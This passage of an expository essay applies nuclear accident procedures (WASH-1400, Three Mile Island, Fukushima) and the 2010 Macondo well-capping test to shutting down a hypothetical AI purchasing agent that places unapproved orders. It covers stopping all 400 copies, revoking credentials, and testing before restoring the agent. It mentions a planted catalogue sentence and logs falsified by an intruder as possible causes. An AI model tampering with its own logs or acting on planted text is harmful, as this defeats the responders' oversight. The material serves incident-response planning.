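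Raso and colleagues also point out that planners don't need to distinguish between two causes that call for the same action. If changes in rainfall and in land use would both lead to higher levees, planners only need to measure the river. Similarly, the responders can shut the agent down at ten o'clock without knowing whether Friday's update or a stolen password is behind the orders, since they would shut it down in either case. They need to identify the cause before they restore the agent, because a rollback would fix the problem only if the update caused it.

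A trigger has to come early enough for the action to work. In adaptive policy pathways, planners map sequences of actions and the conditions for moving from one to the next. *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018) applies this to flooding in New Zealand. A signal gives early warning and a trigger starts the move to the next action, both before the sea reaches a harmful threshold.

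The evidence for these methods is thin. Raso and colleagues demonstrated their criteria on a hypothetical flood policy for the Niger River. Dewar and colleagues acknowledged that nothing done in the short term could prove a planning method effective, and judged theirs by whether planners found it useful. They also describe how planners at Royal Dutch/Shell, worried that a political thaw would let cheap Soviet gas into Europe, identified Mikhail Gorbachev as a possible reformer before the reforms began. But this is one success recounted after the fact, so it cannot show how often signposts mislead planners.

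### A tree for the purchasing agent

Suppose a supplier reports at ten o'clock an order that nobody seems to have approved. This report is the initiating event. The restriction may have failed, but the order may also have been sent before nine and arrived late, or an approver may have forgotten about it. The first branch point in the tree is therefore whether the report is right.

| Branch question | Success criterion | Evidence from outside the agent | Owner | Time limit | Default if nobody can tell |
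|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the report confirmed? | The order left after nine, and the person responsible for approvals did not approve it | Supplier's copy of the order; telephone call to the approver | Incident manager | 10:15 | Pause every copy for an hour, then ask again |
| 2. Has every running copy stopped? | All 400 copies are accounted for, and none sends an order or message for 30 minutes | Hosting company's records for 340 copies; a person at the server for each of the other 60; suppliers' inboxes | Head of operations | 11:00 | Ask suppliers to hold orders from any business whose copy is unaccounted for |
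| 3. Are credentials and scheduled jobs revoked? | Suppliers' systems refuse every old credential, and no scheduled job can restart the agent | Suppliers' login records; job lists taken directly from the servers | Head of security | 12:00 | Ask suppliers to lock the accounts and take orders by telephone |
| 4. Are outside effects reversed or bounded? | For every order and message since eight, the customer has accepted it, the supplier has cancelled it, or both know the most it can cost | Suppliers' records and delivery notes | Head of customer support | 17:00 | Hold all doubtful goods, except supplies that a clinic confirms by telephone |
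| 5. Does the restored version stay within scope? | During a full working day of proposing orders without sending them, it never breaks the written limits | A separate program that compares each proposal with stock records and the limits | Head of product safety | Wednesday, 18:00 | Continue ordering by hand and repeat the test |

The early time limits come from working backwards. Suppose most suppliers load their vans at noon and need an hour to pull an order back. The limit for question 2 is then 11:00, when a request to hold goods must reach them. Before that, the responders need 30 minutes to watch for new orders and 15 minutes for a team of callers to reach the 60 customers who run their own copies, so they must settle question 1 by 10:15.

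Five yes-or-no questions allow 2⁵ = 32 paths, but if every "no" ends the sequence, there are only six end states, one for each "no" and one for answering "yes" to all five. A "no" to question 1 means the alarm was false and the restriction is still in place. A "no" to question 2 means a copy is still running, and a "no" to question 3 means all copies have stopped but some credentials or jobs are still active. A "no" to question 4 means unwanted goods are still on their way, and a "no" to question 5 means the incident is contained but all ordering is done by hand. If every answer is "yes", the agent can return to service.

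"Cannot tell" should have its own exit where it calls for a different action from "no". If the answer to question 2 is "no", the responders know which copy is running and can ask its owner to unplug the server. If they cannot tell, they may not know where to look, so they ask suppliers to hold the goods. With this third answer, each of the five questions has two exits, and the tree has 5 × 2 + 1 = 11 end states. Following all three answers through every question would give 3⁵ = 243 paths, too many to read during an incident. A team that leaves by a "cannot tell" exit can return to the tree once it learns the answer.

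WASH-1400 usually treated what could not be assessed as a failure. In one reactor type, a failure to stop the nuclear reaction could make the core repeatedly expel its cooling water and refill. Nobody knew how long the core would survive this, so the report assumed that it would melt. That was a cautious choice for a study, where overestimating a danger injures nobody. The cautious choice is less obvious for responders, because holding every doubtful order would limit the financial loss but could leave a clinic without dressings. The default for question 4 therefore has an exception.

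A short tree can also leave out work that still matters. Recirculation pumps cannot save a reactor core that has already melted, but revoking the purchasing agent's credentials becomes more urgent if a copy of it is still running. The questions follow the order in which the team confirms results, but people need not act in that order. The head of security should start revoking credentials as soon as the incident manager confirms the report, without waiting for question 2. Each exit should also lead to a list of remaining actions, much as WASH-1400 continued its core-melt paths in a separate tree for the containment building.

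### A clean test of 300 sessions

A criterion can look strict but provide little evidence. The agent runs about 50,000 sessions a day, including sessions where it only reads stock records or writes to a supplier. Suppose a manager proposes a quicker test for question 5, in which the restored version can return to service if it completes 300 sessions without a bad action.

Let *p* be the true share of sessions that contain a bad action. If the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing none in 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

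(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

Dividing three by the number of clean sessions gives a quick approximation. The true rate may be far below 1%, but the test cannot rule out a rate close to it. At 50,000 sessions a day, a 1% rate would mean 500 bad actions a day. A version that took 50 bad actions a day, or one in every 1,000 sessions, would pass the test about 74% of the time.

The team would need about 30,000 clean sessions to lower the bound to five bad actions a day. The full working day in the table provides about 50,000, which lowers the bound to about three a day. The test counts breaches of the written limits rather than disputes, because customers dispute about ten orders on a normal day, and even an agent that works properly would almost never have a day without a dispute.

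These figures assume the sessions are independent. Suppose the 300 sessions came from ten businesses, and that the fault, where present, affects every session at a business. The team then has only ten independent observations. If all ten businesses are clean, the upper bound is about 26%, so the fault could still be present at up to about 100 of the 400 businesses.

The test sessions must also represent normal use. If the cause is a sentence planted in one supplier's catalogue, even 50,000 sessions will miss the fault if none of them opens that catalogue. Testing all day Wednesday would also miss a fault that appears only when the agent prepares month-end orders. The developer could therefore restore the agent to ten businesses first, then 100, then all 400, and keep human approval for large orders and new suppliers until after the end of the month.

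### Design errors

Several steps may depend on the same thing. In one reactor studied in WASH-1400, three safety systems drew water from a single tank, and almost every system needed electricity. WASH-1400 put electric power at the start of the tree as its own step, which raised the number of paths from twelve to thirteen. For the purchasing agent, the shared weakness could be the developer's administrator account, if the responders also use it to revoke credentials. The first question in the tree should then be whether the responders alone control that account. Adding this question would raise the number of end states from six to seven, or from 11 to 13 with "cannot tell" exits.

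Sources of evidence can share a weakness too. If the developer's dashboard and the hosting company's dashboard both display status messages that the agent sends, their agreement is no stronger evidence than either dashboard alone. Raso and colleagues warn that signposts that depend on one another create an illusion of confirmation.

Missing branches are harder to correct. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's risk assessment course, *PRA Basics for Regulatory Applications* (2016), lists incompleteness as a limitation of the method and notes that analysts typically omit errors of commission, which are wrong actions that make matters worse. In this incident, a restaurant manager with empty shelves might restart the agent on the restaurant's own server after the head of operations has recorded every copy as stopped. Adding a branch for restarts would help, as would calling each of the 60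 customers that afternoon.

Dewar and colleagues found that outsiders can be better than an organisation's own staff at imagining how its assumptions might fail. A supplier's warehouse manager might think of duplicate deliveries that the developer's engineers had overlooked. Raso and colleagues suggest monitoring a little more than the plan requires, so that people can notice observations that fit none of the expected explanations and reconsider the plan. For the purchasing agent, the extra measure could be a count of newly opened supplier accounts. The tree also goes out of date. The Commission's course recommends updating risk models as plants change, and a tree for software that changes every Friday needs more frequent review than a reactor's risk model.

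Some criteria, such as "We sent the shutdown command to 400 copies", measure activity instead of effect. "No orders for 30 minutes" is better, but it can mislead when applied to a single copy. Each copy normally sends about five orders an hour. If these come at random times, a running copy has about an 8% chance of sending no orders for half an hour, so about five of the 60 customer-run copies could be silent by chance while all 60 were still running. This is why question 2 also requires a person at each server.

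Finally, a decision point can pass without anyone making the decision. Dewar and colleagues advised planners to decide who would watch each signpost, because the best observer often works for another organisation. Here the suppliers see the orders first, but they have no reason to report them unless someone has asked them to and given them a number to call. Suppose 57 of the 60 customers have confirmed by 11:00 that their copies have stopped. The head of operations may assume that customer support is still calling the other three, while customer support waits for operations to decide whether 57 is enough. In the table, the head of operations makes that decision. They also need a deputy and written authority to ask suppliers to hold goods without first consulting the chief executive.

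## Nuclear accident procedures in use

Responders can shut down the purchasing agent before they know whether an update or a stolen password caused its bad orders. Nuclear operators adopted the same principle after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where operators misread the reactor's condition and cut back its cooling water. Their procedures now start from a few measurable conditions, such as whether enough water is reaching the core, rather than from a diagnosis of the cause.

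### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce the pressure in a reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a control room light had misled the operators. It showed that a signal had gone out to close the valve, but not whether the valve had closed.

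Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water. But the operators had been trained to keep the water in the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam, at a set level. That level was rising even though the system was losing water, because steam forming elsewhere pushed water into the tank. The operators feared that the tank would fill completely, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was out of the water for long periods and was severely damaged. If they had left the flow alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

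The written procedures encouraged this mistake. Eytchison (1979), in *Technical Assessment of Operating, Abnormal, and Emergency Procedures*, examined 15 of the plant's 70 procedures for the Commission's staff and judged four inadequate. The procedure for a loss of cooling water gave operators no objectives and left them unsure which section applied. It also required them to reduce the emergency flow however severe the accident. Another procedure set a maximum level for the pressuriser and made no exception for emergencies. In general, the procedures emphasised avoiding equipment damage more than keeping the core cool.

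In a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant 18 months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open and operators had also interfered with the emergency water. No serious harm followed because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and the operators isolated the valve after about 20 minutes. As the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island recounts, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have damaged the fuel. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC told other plants what their operators should do.

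WASH-1400, the reactor study that introduced event trees, had also shown that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks the NRC concentrated on, and could do as much harm. But nobody had turned that finding into usable instructions for the control room.

### Symptoms and safety functions

An event-based procedure is written for a particular accident, such as a broken pipe, so operators must identify the accident before choosing the right procedure. A symptom-based procedure starts from what the instruments show. After Three Mile Island, the NRC's *Task HF4* set the goal of letting operators control a disturbance without first diagnosing the event that started it.

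The symptoms show whether the plant is still performing its safety functions, such as controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat, keeping enough water in the cooling system and keeping radioactive material inside the containment building. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Accident Management Insights after the Fukushima Daiichi NPP Accident* (2014) recommends that procedures rely on quantities that staff can measure directly or work out with simple calculations. For accidents more severe than the plant's design allows for, it recommends using symptoms alone.

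A single symptom can still mislead. The operators at Three Mile Island responded to the pressuriser's level, which was a poor guide to whether water covered the core. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a study prepared after that accident, also warned that different accidents can produce similar symptoms, which may lead operators to an ambiguous diagnosis and an ineffective response. It proposed drawing event trees of the operators' actions beforehand and checking that the instructions would work on each path, so that operators don't have to work through the trees during an accident.

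Operators also don't need to know how likely the accident was. NEI Magazine describes shared procedures for boiling-water reactors that are not limited to the accidents selected in risk assessments, so they also cover sequences with a very small calculated probability. European reviews after Fukushima similarly recommended that a low estimate of risk should never be the only reason to leave a scenario out of the guidelines.

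Operators need readable instruments as well as better procedures. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident at Three Mile Island, and operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The NRC's *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1983) therefore called for a concise display of the most important readings. It asked plants to coordinate this display with new procedures, training and a review of the control room.

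### How severe accident guidelines work

Emergency procedures are meant to prevent damage to the fuel. If they fail, plant staff use severe accident management guidelines to stop the damage from spreading, keep the containment building intact and limit the release of radioactive material.

Staff switch procedures when a measurable entry condition is met, such as the coolant leaving the core reaching a set temperature or a failure to keep the water in the reactor above a minimum level. *Use of Supporting Software Tool for Decision-Making During Low-Probability Severe Accident Management* (Štrubelj, Debelak and colleagues, 2022) describes decision software developed for a reference plant where staff switch at 650°C. In the paper's simulation of a station blackout, a loss of electricity from both inside and outside the plant, the coolant passed this temperature after about two hours.

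The condition has to be unambiguous, easy to use, and early enough to allow for the time people take to recognise it. Even a good measurement can fail to meet these requirements. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency cites experiments in which thermometers above a test core did not show how hot the fuel's metal casing was.

Authority may then pass from the control room to more senior staff, while a technical support centre assesses the plant and recommends actions. Decisions at this stage can require information the control room does not have. But the handover is risky, because for a few minutes each group may think the other is in charge. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency therefore advises against a formal transfer until the new decision-maker is ready to make the first decision.

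The support centre checks the plant's main readings in a fixed order of priority. In the simplified guidelines that Štrubelj and colleagues used, the response to a low water level in the steam generators is to add water, which removes heat from the reactor. The response to high pressure in the cooling system is to reduce it, because molten fuel could otherwise burst out of the reactor with enough force to threaten the containment building. Another guide covers adding water to the cooling system. The centre repeats the checks throughout the accident, because a pump that was broken an hour ago may now be working.

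Many plants with pressurised-water reactors keep a separate, shorter list of urgent threats, such as a large release of radioactivity, very high pressure in the containment building or a dangerous concentration of hydrogen. If one of these passes its limit, the team leaves the ordinary list and deals with it immediately. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Informing Severe Accident Management Guidance and Actions for Nuclear Power Plants* (2018) calls the ordinary instructions "severe accident guides" and the urgent ones "severe challenge guides".

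The team considers what harm an action might do before taking it. Flooding the space under a reactor may stop molten fuel from breaking through the vessel, but if the fuel breaks through anyway, it can hit the water and cause a steam explosion. Emergency procedures can prescribe exact steps because engineers have worked out the consequences in advance. In a severe accident, both the state of the plant and the effect of an action may be uncertain, so the guidelines usually list actions with their benefits and drawbacks and leave the choice to the team.

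The team then checks whether the action worked. If it has started a pump to fill a steam generator, it should look for a rising water level in the generator. A light showing that the pump is on would be weak evidence, for the same reason the valve's light was at Three Mile Island. If the level does not rise, the team returns to the list and considers another way to remove the heat.

### The delayed venting at Fukushima

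On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and left Unit 1 without electricity. Later simulations suggest that damage to the unit's core began within four or five hours. As pressure rose in the containment vessel, the staff considered venting it, which means deliberately releasing gas to keep the vessel from breaking. Venting also releases radioactive material, but not venting may lead to a larger, uncontrolled release.

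The plant's manager ordered staff to prepare for venting shortly after midnight, and the government agreed within two hours. Operators normally open the vent valves from the control room, using electricity and compressed air, but they had neither. They had to find out which valves they could open by hand, and they also waited for confirmation that nearby residents had left. Soon after nine in the morning, a team opened one valve partway. A team sent to another valve turned back because of high radiation. Workers eventually connected a portable air compressor, and the pressure fell at about half past two in the afternoon, more than 14 hours after the order. About an hour later, hydrogen exploded in the reactor building.

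Faster venting could not have prevented the first damage to the core, which had probably begun before the order. It might have reduced the hydrogen that leaked into the building, but nobody can be sure it would have prevented the explosion.

The delay shows that a correct decision is not enough if the means of carrying it out have failed too. Such delays also affect where to set a trigger. Suppose a containment vessel can hold for six hours after its pressure reaches a certain limit. A rule to start preparing to vent at that limit works if venting takes two hours but fails if it takes fourteen. Planners therefore need to measure how long the action takes under accident conditions, including darkness, radiation and loss of power.

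### What the reviews after Fukushima recommended

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency formed a task group of regulators and technical experts, which surveyed member countries and collected practices that it considered worth adopting. The group expects instruments to become less reliable as an accident gets worse, and warns that some may stop working altogether, so it advises plants to have other ways to obtain the most important readings. It also advises them to keep paper copies of the guidelines and of precalculated graphs, because a computer that holds the instructions may lose power at the same time as the pumps.

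The group also accepted measures that would be unacceptable in ordinary operation. Staff may use equipment for purposes its designers did not intend, connect temporary pumps or cool a reactor with salt water. Planners should walk through the plant to check whether people could carry out such measures, because a plan may depend on a valve behind a locked door or in a room that nobody can enter safely.

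Venting is especially difficult because its effects reach beyond the plant. The plant's emergency organisation is responsible for the decision, but Fukushima showed how hard it is to decide without local authorities. The group advised plants to identify such actions beforehand, agree on who decides, and tell local authorities as early as possible when they expect to act. This leaves more time for evacuation and makes it less likely that workers who are ready to open a valve will have to wait while officials discuss whether to allow it.

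Several reactors can also fail at once and need the same staff and portable pumps. Venting at one may expose people working at another to radiation. Guidelines from before Fukushima often dealt with a single reactor, so the group recommended extending them to accidents that involve several reactors, last a long time, or occur in the pools that hold used fuel.

### Diagrams, simulations and decision software

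Researchers have tried to help support centres compare actions more systematically. An influence diagram uses shapes for decisions, uncertain facts and outcomes, and arrows to show which affect which. *The Use of Influence Diagrams for Evaluating Severe Accident Management Strategies* (Jae and Apostolakis, 1992) applies one to the decision whether to flood the space under a reactor during a blackout, and argues that such diagrams are much simpler than decision trees. For example, a choice between two actions with five uncertain yes-or-no facts gives a tree 2⁶ = 64 paths, while an influence diagram needs only seven shapes, one for the decision, five for the facts and one for the outcome. The diagram makes the problem easier to read, but calculating the best action from it still requires someone to supply the probabilities.

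*A framework for the assessment of severe accident management strategies* also used both kinds of diagram to judge whether a strategy was feasible, whether it would work and what harm it might do. Its examples included flooding and deliberately reducing pressure. Analysts can do this work before an accident, when they have time to debate the numbers.

Simulation can supply some of those numbers. Groth, Denman and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Procedures*, ran more than 600 simulated accidents on a simplified design for a small reactor, varying which valves failed and when. They used 155 of the runs to build a Bayesian network, a model that updates the probabilities of possible causes as new readings arrive. In one example, a low temperature at the top of the core raised the probability that a certain valve had failed to open from 0.1% to about 23%. The model can produce these estimates quickly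 because the slow physical calculations are already finished.

Groth and colleagues described their numbers as illustrative and did not test the model on operators. They hoped it could also help with accidents that nobody had simulated, by drawing on similar ones. That is plausible if the new accident involves the same valves and physics, but less so if it involves a failure none of the simulations included.

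Štrubelj and colleagues went further and built Severa, prototype software intended mainly for training support centre staff. It works in cycles of 10 to 20 minutes. It reads eight measurements, estimates the condition of the core, cooling system and containment building, predicts what will happen if nobody acts, and ranks the available actions. In one simulated blackout, staff could either spend about 30 minutes repairing the plant's fixed equipment or set up less suitable portable equipment in 10 minutes. Severa gave these probabilities:

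| Outcome | Repair fixed equipment | Set up portable equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Containment fails within hours | 0.17% | 0.58% |
| Containment fails within days | 3.21% | 12.58% |
| Containment holds or the damaged core stays inside the reactor | 96.62% | 86.84% |

Severa therefore recommended the slower repair. But the recommendation depends on the 30-minute estimate, and at Fukushima a task that normally takes minutes took more than half a day. A team using the software should ask how long the repair could take before the portable equipment became the better choice.

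The developers tested Severa on 275 cases. They worked out the expected results separately, compared them with the software's and corrected errors until every case passed. This is good evidence that the software calculates what they intended, but weaker evidence about a real plant, because the expected results came from their own analyses and knowledge of accidents. They reported no trial in which plant staff made decisions with and without Severa. They also cautioned that its probabilities apply only to an early phase of an accident and are meant for ranking actions, not for predicting actual releases.

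### What decades of use can show

Plants verify that their guidelines are correct and match the plant, and validate that trained staff can follow them. To validate them, staff may use a simulator, walk through the steps without operating the equipment, or discuss a scenario. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency says that the people who validate the guidelines should not be those who wrote them.

These checks can reveal that a valve is out of reach or that a team of four has been assigned work that requires six people. It is harder to show that the actions would limit a real accident. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency found little guidance on how to validate severe accident guidelines, partly because existing simulators represent such accidents poorly. Simulator experiments with operators are more informative about less severe emergencies, which simulators can reproduce more accurately.

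Real accidents are too rare to test whether the guidelines improve results. If a severe accident happened once in every 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, 400 reactors would have one about every 25 years. Researchers would have to wait centuries to compare results with and without guidelines, and the plants would change in the meantime.

The effects of the changes made after Three Mile Island are also hard to separate. The NRC's *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission* (1989) lists new procedures alongside new training, harder examinations, simulators, redesigned control rooms and better sharing of experience between plants. If American plants became safer in the 1980s, the procedures may have contributed, but nobody can say how much.

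Widespread adoption shows that trained people can work with symptom-based procedures and that regulators in many countries consider them sensible. The argument that they work relies mainly on reasoning about accidents such as Three Mile Island, where operators could have saved the core without knowing that a relief valve was stuck open. That reasoning is strong for Three Mile Island, which prompted the switch to these procedures, but weaker for accidents in which several failures call for opposite actions.

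### How far a reactor resembles an AI system

A developer could define three safety functions for the purchasing agent: no order or message reaches a supplier without a person's approval, responders can stop every copy of the agent, and clinics can still obtain supplies. Responders could check these every fifteen minutes without knowing what caused the bad orders. They could keep a separate list of urgent threats, such as a clinic with less than a day's supplies or an intruder who still controls an administrator's account.

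Like an event tree, a list of safety functions may be incomplete. A reactor's list comes from well-understood physics, and engineers can calculate how much cooling is enough, but nobody can calculate in the same way which functions would keep an AI agent harmless. Even reactors have surprised their experts. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner and the NRC had agreed that even a large leak would not produce a significant amount of hydrogen for weeks. In the accident, a much smaller leak produced enough hydrogen to burn within ten hours. Hydrogen was at least a known substance with known dangers, whereas an AI agent with access to many tools can go wrong in far more ways.

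The instruments also differ, because an intruder who controls the agent's logs could falsify them in whatever way is most likely to reassure the operators, whereas a broken thermometer may give a false reading only by accident.

Responsibility is also more widely spread. A nuclear plant has one operator and a fence around it, while customers run 60 of the agent's copies on their own servers. The developer may face a milder form of the venting problem at Fukushima, because it could decide quickly but would need people in 60 other places to carry out the decision. The agent also changes every Friday, whereas groups of reactor owners usually issue general revisions of their shared guidelines every five to ten years.

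In other respects, the AI developer has an easier task. A reactor keeps producing heat after the nuclear reaction stops, so operators have to keep cooling it. Once a copy of the purchasing agent has actually stopped, it places no more orders, although responders still have to deal with goods already in transit. The developer can also rehearse with the real system, while nuclear plant operators cannot rehearse with a melting core. It could connect 400 test copies to invented suppliers, make some of the copies place bad orders, disable the main dashboard and measure how long responders take to stop every copy.

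## The 2010 test that closed the Macondo oil well

In July 2010, US officials and the oil company BP agreed on two pressure thresholds and three time limits to guide decisions in a single test of the blown-out Macondo oil well, and used them within days. This decision structure was much smaller than the severe accident guidelines for nuclear plants, which staff have rarely had to use in a real accident. The pressure reading fell between the two thresholds, which could mean either that the well was sound or that oil was leaking underground.

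### Why closing the well was dangerous

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on top of BP's Macondo well, failed to seal the well, and oil began to pour into the Gulf of Mexico about 5,000 feet below the surface. In early May, BP lowered a steel dome over the leak, but icy crystals of gas and water clogged it. In late May, BP tried a "top kill", pumping heavy mud into the top of the well fast enough to force the oil back down, but this also failed.

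BP had also considered bolting a second set of valves, known as a capping stack, onto the first and closing it, but set this idea aside after the top kill. One of the steel pipes lining the well had rupture disks, weak points that burst to relieve pressure before a pipe collapses. BP suspected that some had burst in the original accident and that the mud had escaped through them into the rock. If so, closing the top of the well would force oil out the same way.

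*Scientific basis for safely shutting in the Macondo Well* (Hickman, Hsieh and colleagues, 2012) explains that the oil could then have cracked open the weak rock about 4,000 feet below the seabed, and that the crack might have grown upwards until oil came out of the seabed. Thick layers of sand can stop such a crack by soaking up the oil, but there was too little sand near the well to rely on this. Engineers can't cap a stretch of seabed as they can a well. According to Eos' *The Deepwater Horizon Disaster and Modeling Under Pressure* (2020), Paul Hsieh, a government hydrologist, later estimated that the reservoir could have lost up to four times as much oil as it already had.

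BP's theory turned out to be wrong. Tyagi, Smith and Bourgoyne (2011), in *Analysis of Well Containment and Control Attempts*, concluded that BP had probably just pumped too slowly. Before the top kill, a pressure difference of about 800 pounds per square inch (psi) was driving oil out through the damaged valves. With the pumps delivering 80 barrels of mud a minute, the difference was about 3,400 psi. Flow through an opening rises with the square root of the pressure across it, so if only mud was flowing out by then, the oil had been escaping at about

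80 × √(800 / 3,400) ≈ 39 barrels a minute

or 56,000 barrels a day. The official estimate at the time was 5,000. By the same method, stopping the oil would have taken about 109 barrels of mud a minute. BP could have done this calculation in May with readings from the top kill itself. Tyagi and colleagues think that fear of an underground leak may have delayed the cap, though a lack of components may also have contributed.

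### Two sets of thresholds

In mid-June, the government formed a Well Integrity Team of scientists and engineers to work out whether BP could close the well safely. The plan they arrived at was to close the cap briefly and watch the pressure. In a sound well the pressure should climb until it balanced the pressure of the reservoir, while in a leaking well it should level off sooner. Hickman and colleagues give the protocol that BP and the government agreed on:

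| Pressure levels off at | Likely explanation | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6,000 psi | Oil is escaping below the seabed | Reopen within 6 hours |
| 6,000 to 7,500 psi | A slow leak, or a reservoir more depleted than expected | 24 hours, to find out which |
| Above 7,500 psi | The well is sound | At least 48 hours |

The team had calculated that about 100,000 barrels would have to leak into the rock before any oil reached the seabed, and the government decided to allow no more than 20,000. The team also concluded that the cracks would close again if BP reopened the well quickly enough, so closing the valve could be undone, but only for a limited time.

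The national laboratories had worked out a different version before the test. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Well Integrity During Shut-In Operations* (2010) puts the upper threshold at 8,000 psi and combines the three pressure bands with three durations, so a reading that justified a short closure might not justify a long one. A closure of less than a day might serve some operational need, one of up to ten days could last through a hurricane, and one of up to 100 days would keep oil out of the Gulf while engineers finished drilling a second well, called a relief well, to plug the first from below.

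The laboratories were also more cautious about what the bands meant. Even above 8,000 psi, they would say only that the well might be sound. Below 6,000 psi, they wanted BP to end the test immediately, because more oil would then be entering the rock than was already entering the sea. They opposed any long closure unless BP could continuously monitor for cracks growing towards the seabed.

A reading of 7,700 psi would have allowed at least 48 hours of testing under the agreed protocol but would have counted as doubtful under the laboratories' version. The agreed protocol was easier to use because it set one time limit for each reading. But it did not settle what to do if 24 hours passed in the middle band without an answer.

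### How large a leak the pressure could hide

The laboratories' simplest model shows why no reading could prove that the well was sound. The pressure in the reservoir was 11,850 psi, and the calculated pressure at the bottom of the flowing well was 6,500 psi. The oil therefore lost 5,350 psi on its way into the well. If that loss is proportional to the flow, then closing the valve at the top removes all of it in a sound well, but a leak keeps some oil moving and so keeps some of the loss. With *F* as the flow before closure and *L* as the leak, the pressure at the top of the closed well falls short by

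5,350 × *L* / *F*

A leak of 1% of the flow thus lowers the reading by about 50 psi.

Engineers could have detected that easily if they had known what pressure to expect from a sound well. The unknown amount of gas in the well made the expected pressure uncertain by about 500 psi, and BP estimated that reservoir depletion added about 800 psi of uncertainty. The total, 1,300 psi, was 26 times the effect of a 1% leak, so a leak of roughly a quarter of the flow, or about 13,000 barrels a day, could go unnoticed. Better gauges would not have helped much, because the expected measurement error was only about 25 psi.

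The model also assumes that the main obstruction was deep in the well. If the obstruction was above the leak, the reading would be the same whether or not oil was escaping. The laboratories thought that position unlikely but could not rule it out.

### The night of 15 July

BP was ready to start on 13 July, but Thad Allen, the retired Coast Guard admiral in charge of the federal response, postponed the test. Oil & Gas Journal's *Scientists, BP delay well integrity test for more analysis* attributes the delay to a debate among scientists and industry experts over how to interpret the pressure. The White House's *Readout of President Obama's Call With Admiral Allen and Secretary Chu* (2010) adds that officials wanted assurance that the test would not irreparably harm the well. They resolved these concerns in about a day, and repairing a small leak in the cap took another day.

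On the afternoon of 15 July, BP closed the valve in steps, pausing ten minutes between them. For the first time in 87 days, no oil flowed into the Gulf. Within hours the pressure reached about 6,600 psi and was barely rising. The Jackson School of Geosciences' *Uncharted Waters* gives the first reaction of Peter Flemings, a geologist on the Well Integrity Team: "now what do we do?"

BP believed the well was sound and the reservoir more depleted than expected, so it wanted to keep the cap closed. The government's science advisers thought the same figure indicated a leak, which one member of the team estimated at about 3,500 barrels a day. After an hour and a half, they agreed BP should reopen the well.

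Kevin Cook, a Coast Guard admiral, then reminded the other officials that both sides had foreseen a reading in this range and had agreed to allow 24 hours. They left the cap closed overnight. Even if the advisers were right, a day's leak of 3,500 barrels would use up less than a fifth of the 20,000 the government had decided to allow. The government still intended to reopen the well after the 24 hours unless someone gave a good reason not to.

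Hsieh, at his office in California, had until morning to look for one. BP was restricting access to the pressure data for fear of insider trading, so a colleague in Houston photographed the curve on a screen and sent the photo to Hsieh's phone. Hsieh had never modelled an oil well. Using software designed for groundwater, he represented the reservoir as a square block with sealed sides, simulated 86 days of flow at 55,000 barrels a day, and then reduced the flow to zero in six steps.

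The most important assumption was how much water surrounded the oil, since water pushing in from the sides keeps the pressure up. BP had estimated four times as much water as oil, and the 7,500 psi threshold depended partly on that estimate. When Hsieh set the water's contribution to zero, the model produced 6,600 psi even with no leak. According to Eos, he ran the model three times, with different units and code, to guard against mistakes.

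The following morning, Hsieh and BP each presented the case for a sound well, and the government let the closure continue. Hsieh (2011), in *Application of MODFLOW for oil reservoir simulation during the Deepwater Horizon Crisis*, states only that a reasonable scenario without a leak can explain the 6,600 psi pressure. He had adjusted the model until it matched the pressure, and someone else might have made a model of a leaking well match just as closely. The officials therefore needed other evidence to find out whether there was a leak.

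### Checking for a leak from outside the well

From then on, BP and the government each reviewed the evidence every six hours, later every 12, and then every 24. They had a standing rule to reopen the well immediately if they found signs of a leak.

On the second day, the model predicted a clear rise in pressure, but the real pressure rose only slightly, and some of the team again feared a leak. Flemings went through BP's geological data and concluded that the reservoir was long and narrow, not square. With that change, the model fitted the pressure readings again and continued to fit them until early August. The long shape also matched what geologists knew about how rivers of sand had settled in that part of the Gulf, and the team kept comparing the revised model with new readings. Without these checks, the new fit would not have been very convincing, because people can hold on to a mistaken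 belief by revising a model after it fails.

The seismic surveys were more independent. Ships sent sound waves into the seabed along the same lines before and after the closure, up to four lines a day, and analysts usually processed each one within 24 hours. Oil or gas collecting in a layer of sand would have changed the echoes. Hickman and colleagues calculated that the surveys could miss a pool of between 6,000 and 14,000 barrels, depending on its shape. By the eleventh day they had found nothing, so the leak could be no larger than

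14,000 barrels / 11 days ≈ 1,300 barrels a day

This limit fell each day the surveys found nothing. More importantly, a pool too small to detect was also smaller than the 20,000 barrels the government had decided to allow. The comparison assumes that the oil would gather in the layer of sand the team had modelled.

Other ships used sonar to look for gas bubbles rising from the seabed. A microphone and a vibration sensor on the well monitored it for flowing oil or breaking steel. The sonar detected bubbles at the wellhead, and underwater robots traced them to a small, harmless leak in a seal between the valves.

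On 18 July, there was a more worrying report of something seeping from the seabed. The Los Angeles Times' *Seep near capped well worries U.S* (2010) reports that the government let BP keep the well closed but told it to be ready to reopen it. In a letter quoted by the Associated Press (2010), Allen gave BP four hours to investigate and report any seep. He would require reopening only if BP confirmed that oil or gas was seeping near the wellhead. By the next day, it was clear that the seep was natural. If the responders had treated every possible sign of a leak as a real one, they would have restarted the spill because of gas unrelated to the well.

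In the same letter, Allen asked for a written procedure for opening the valve as quickly as possible. By then the well had been closed for three days. The plan depended on being able to reopen the well quickly, so he should have had that procedure before the test began.

### Structure, expertise and luck

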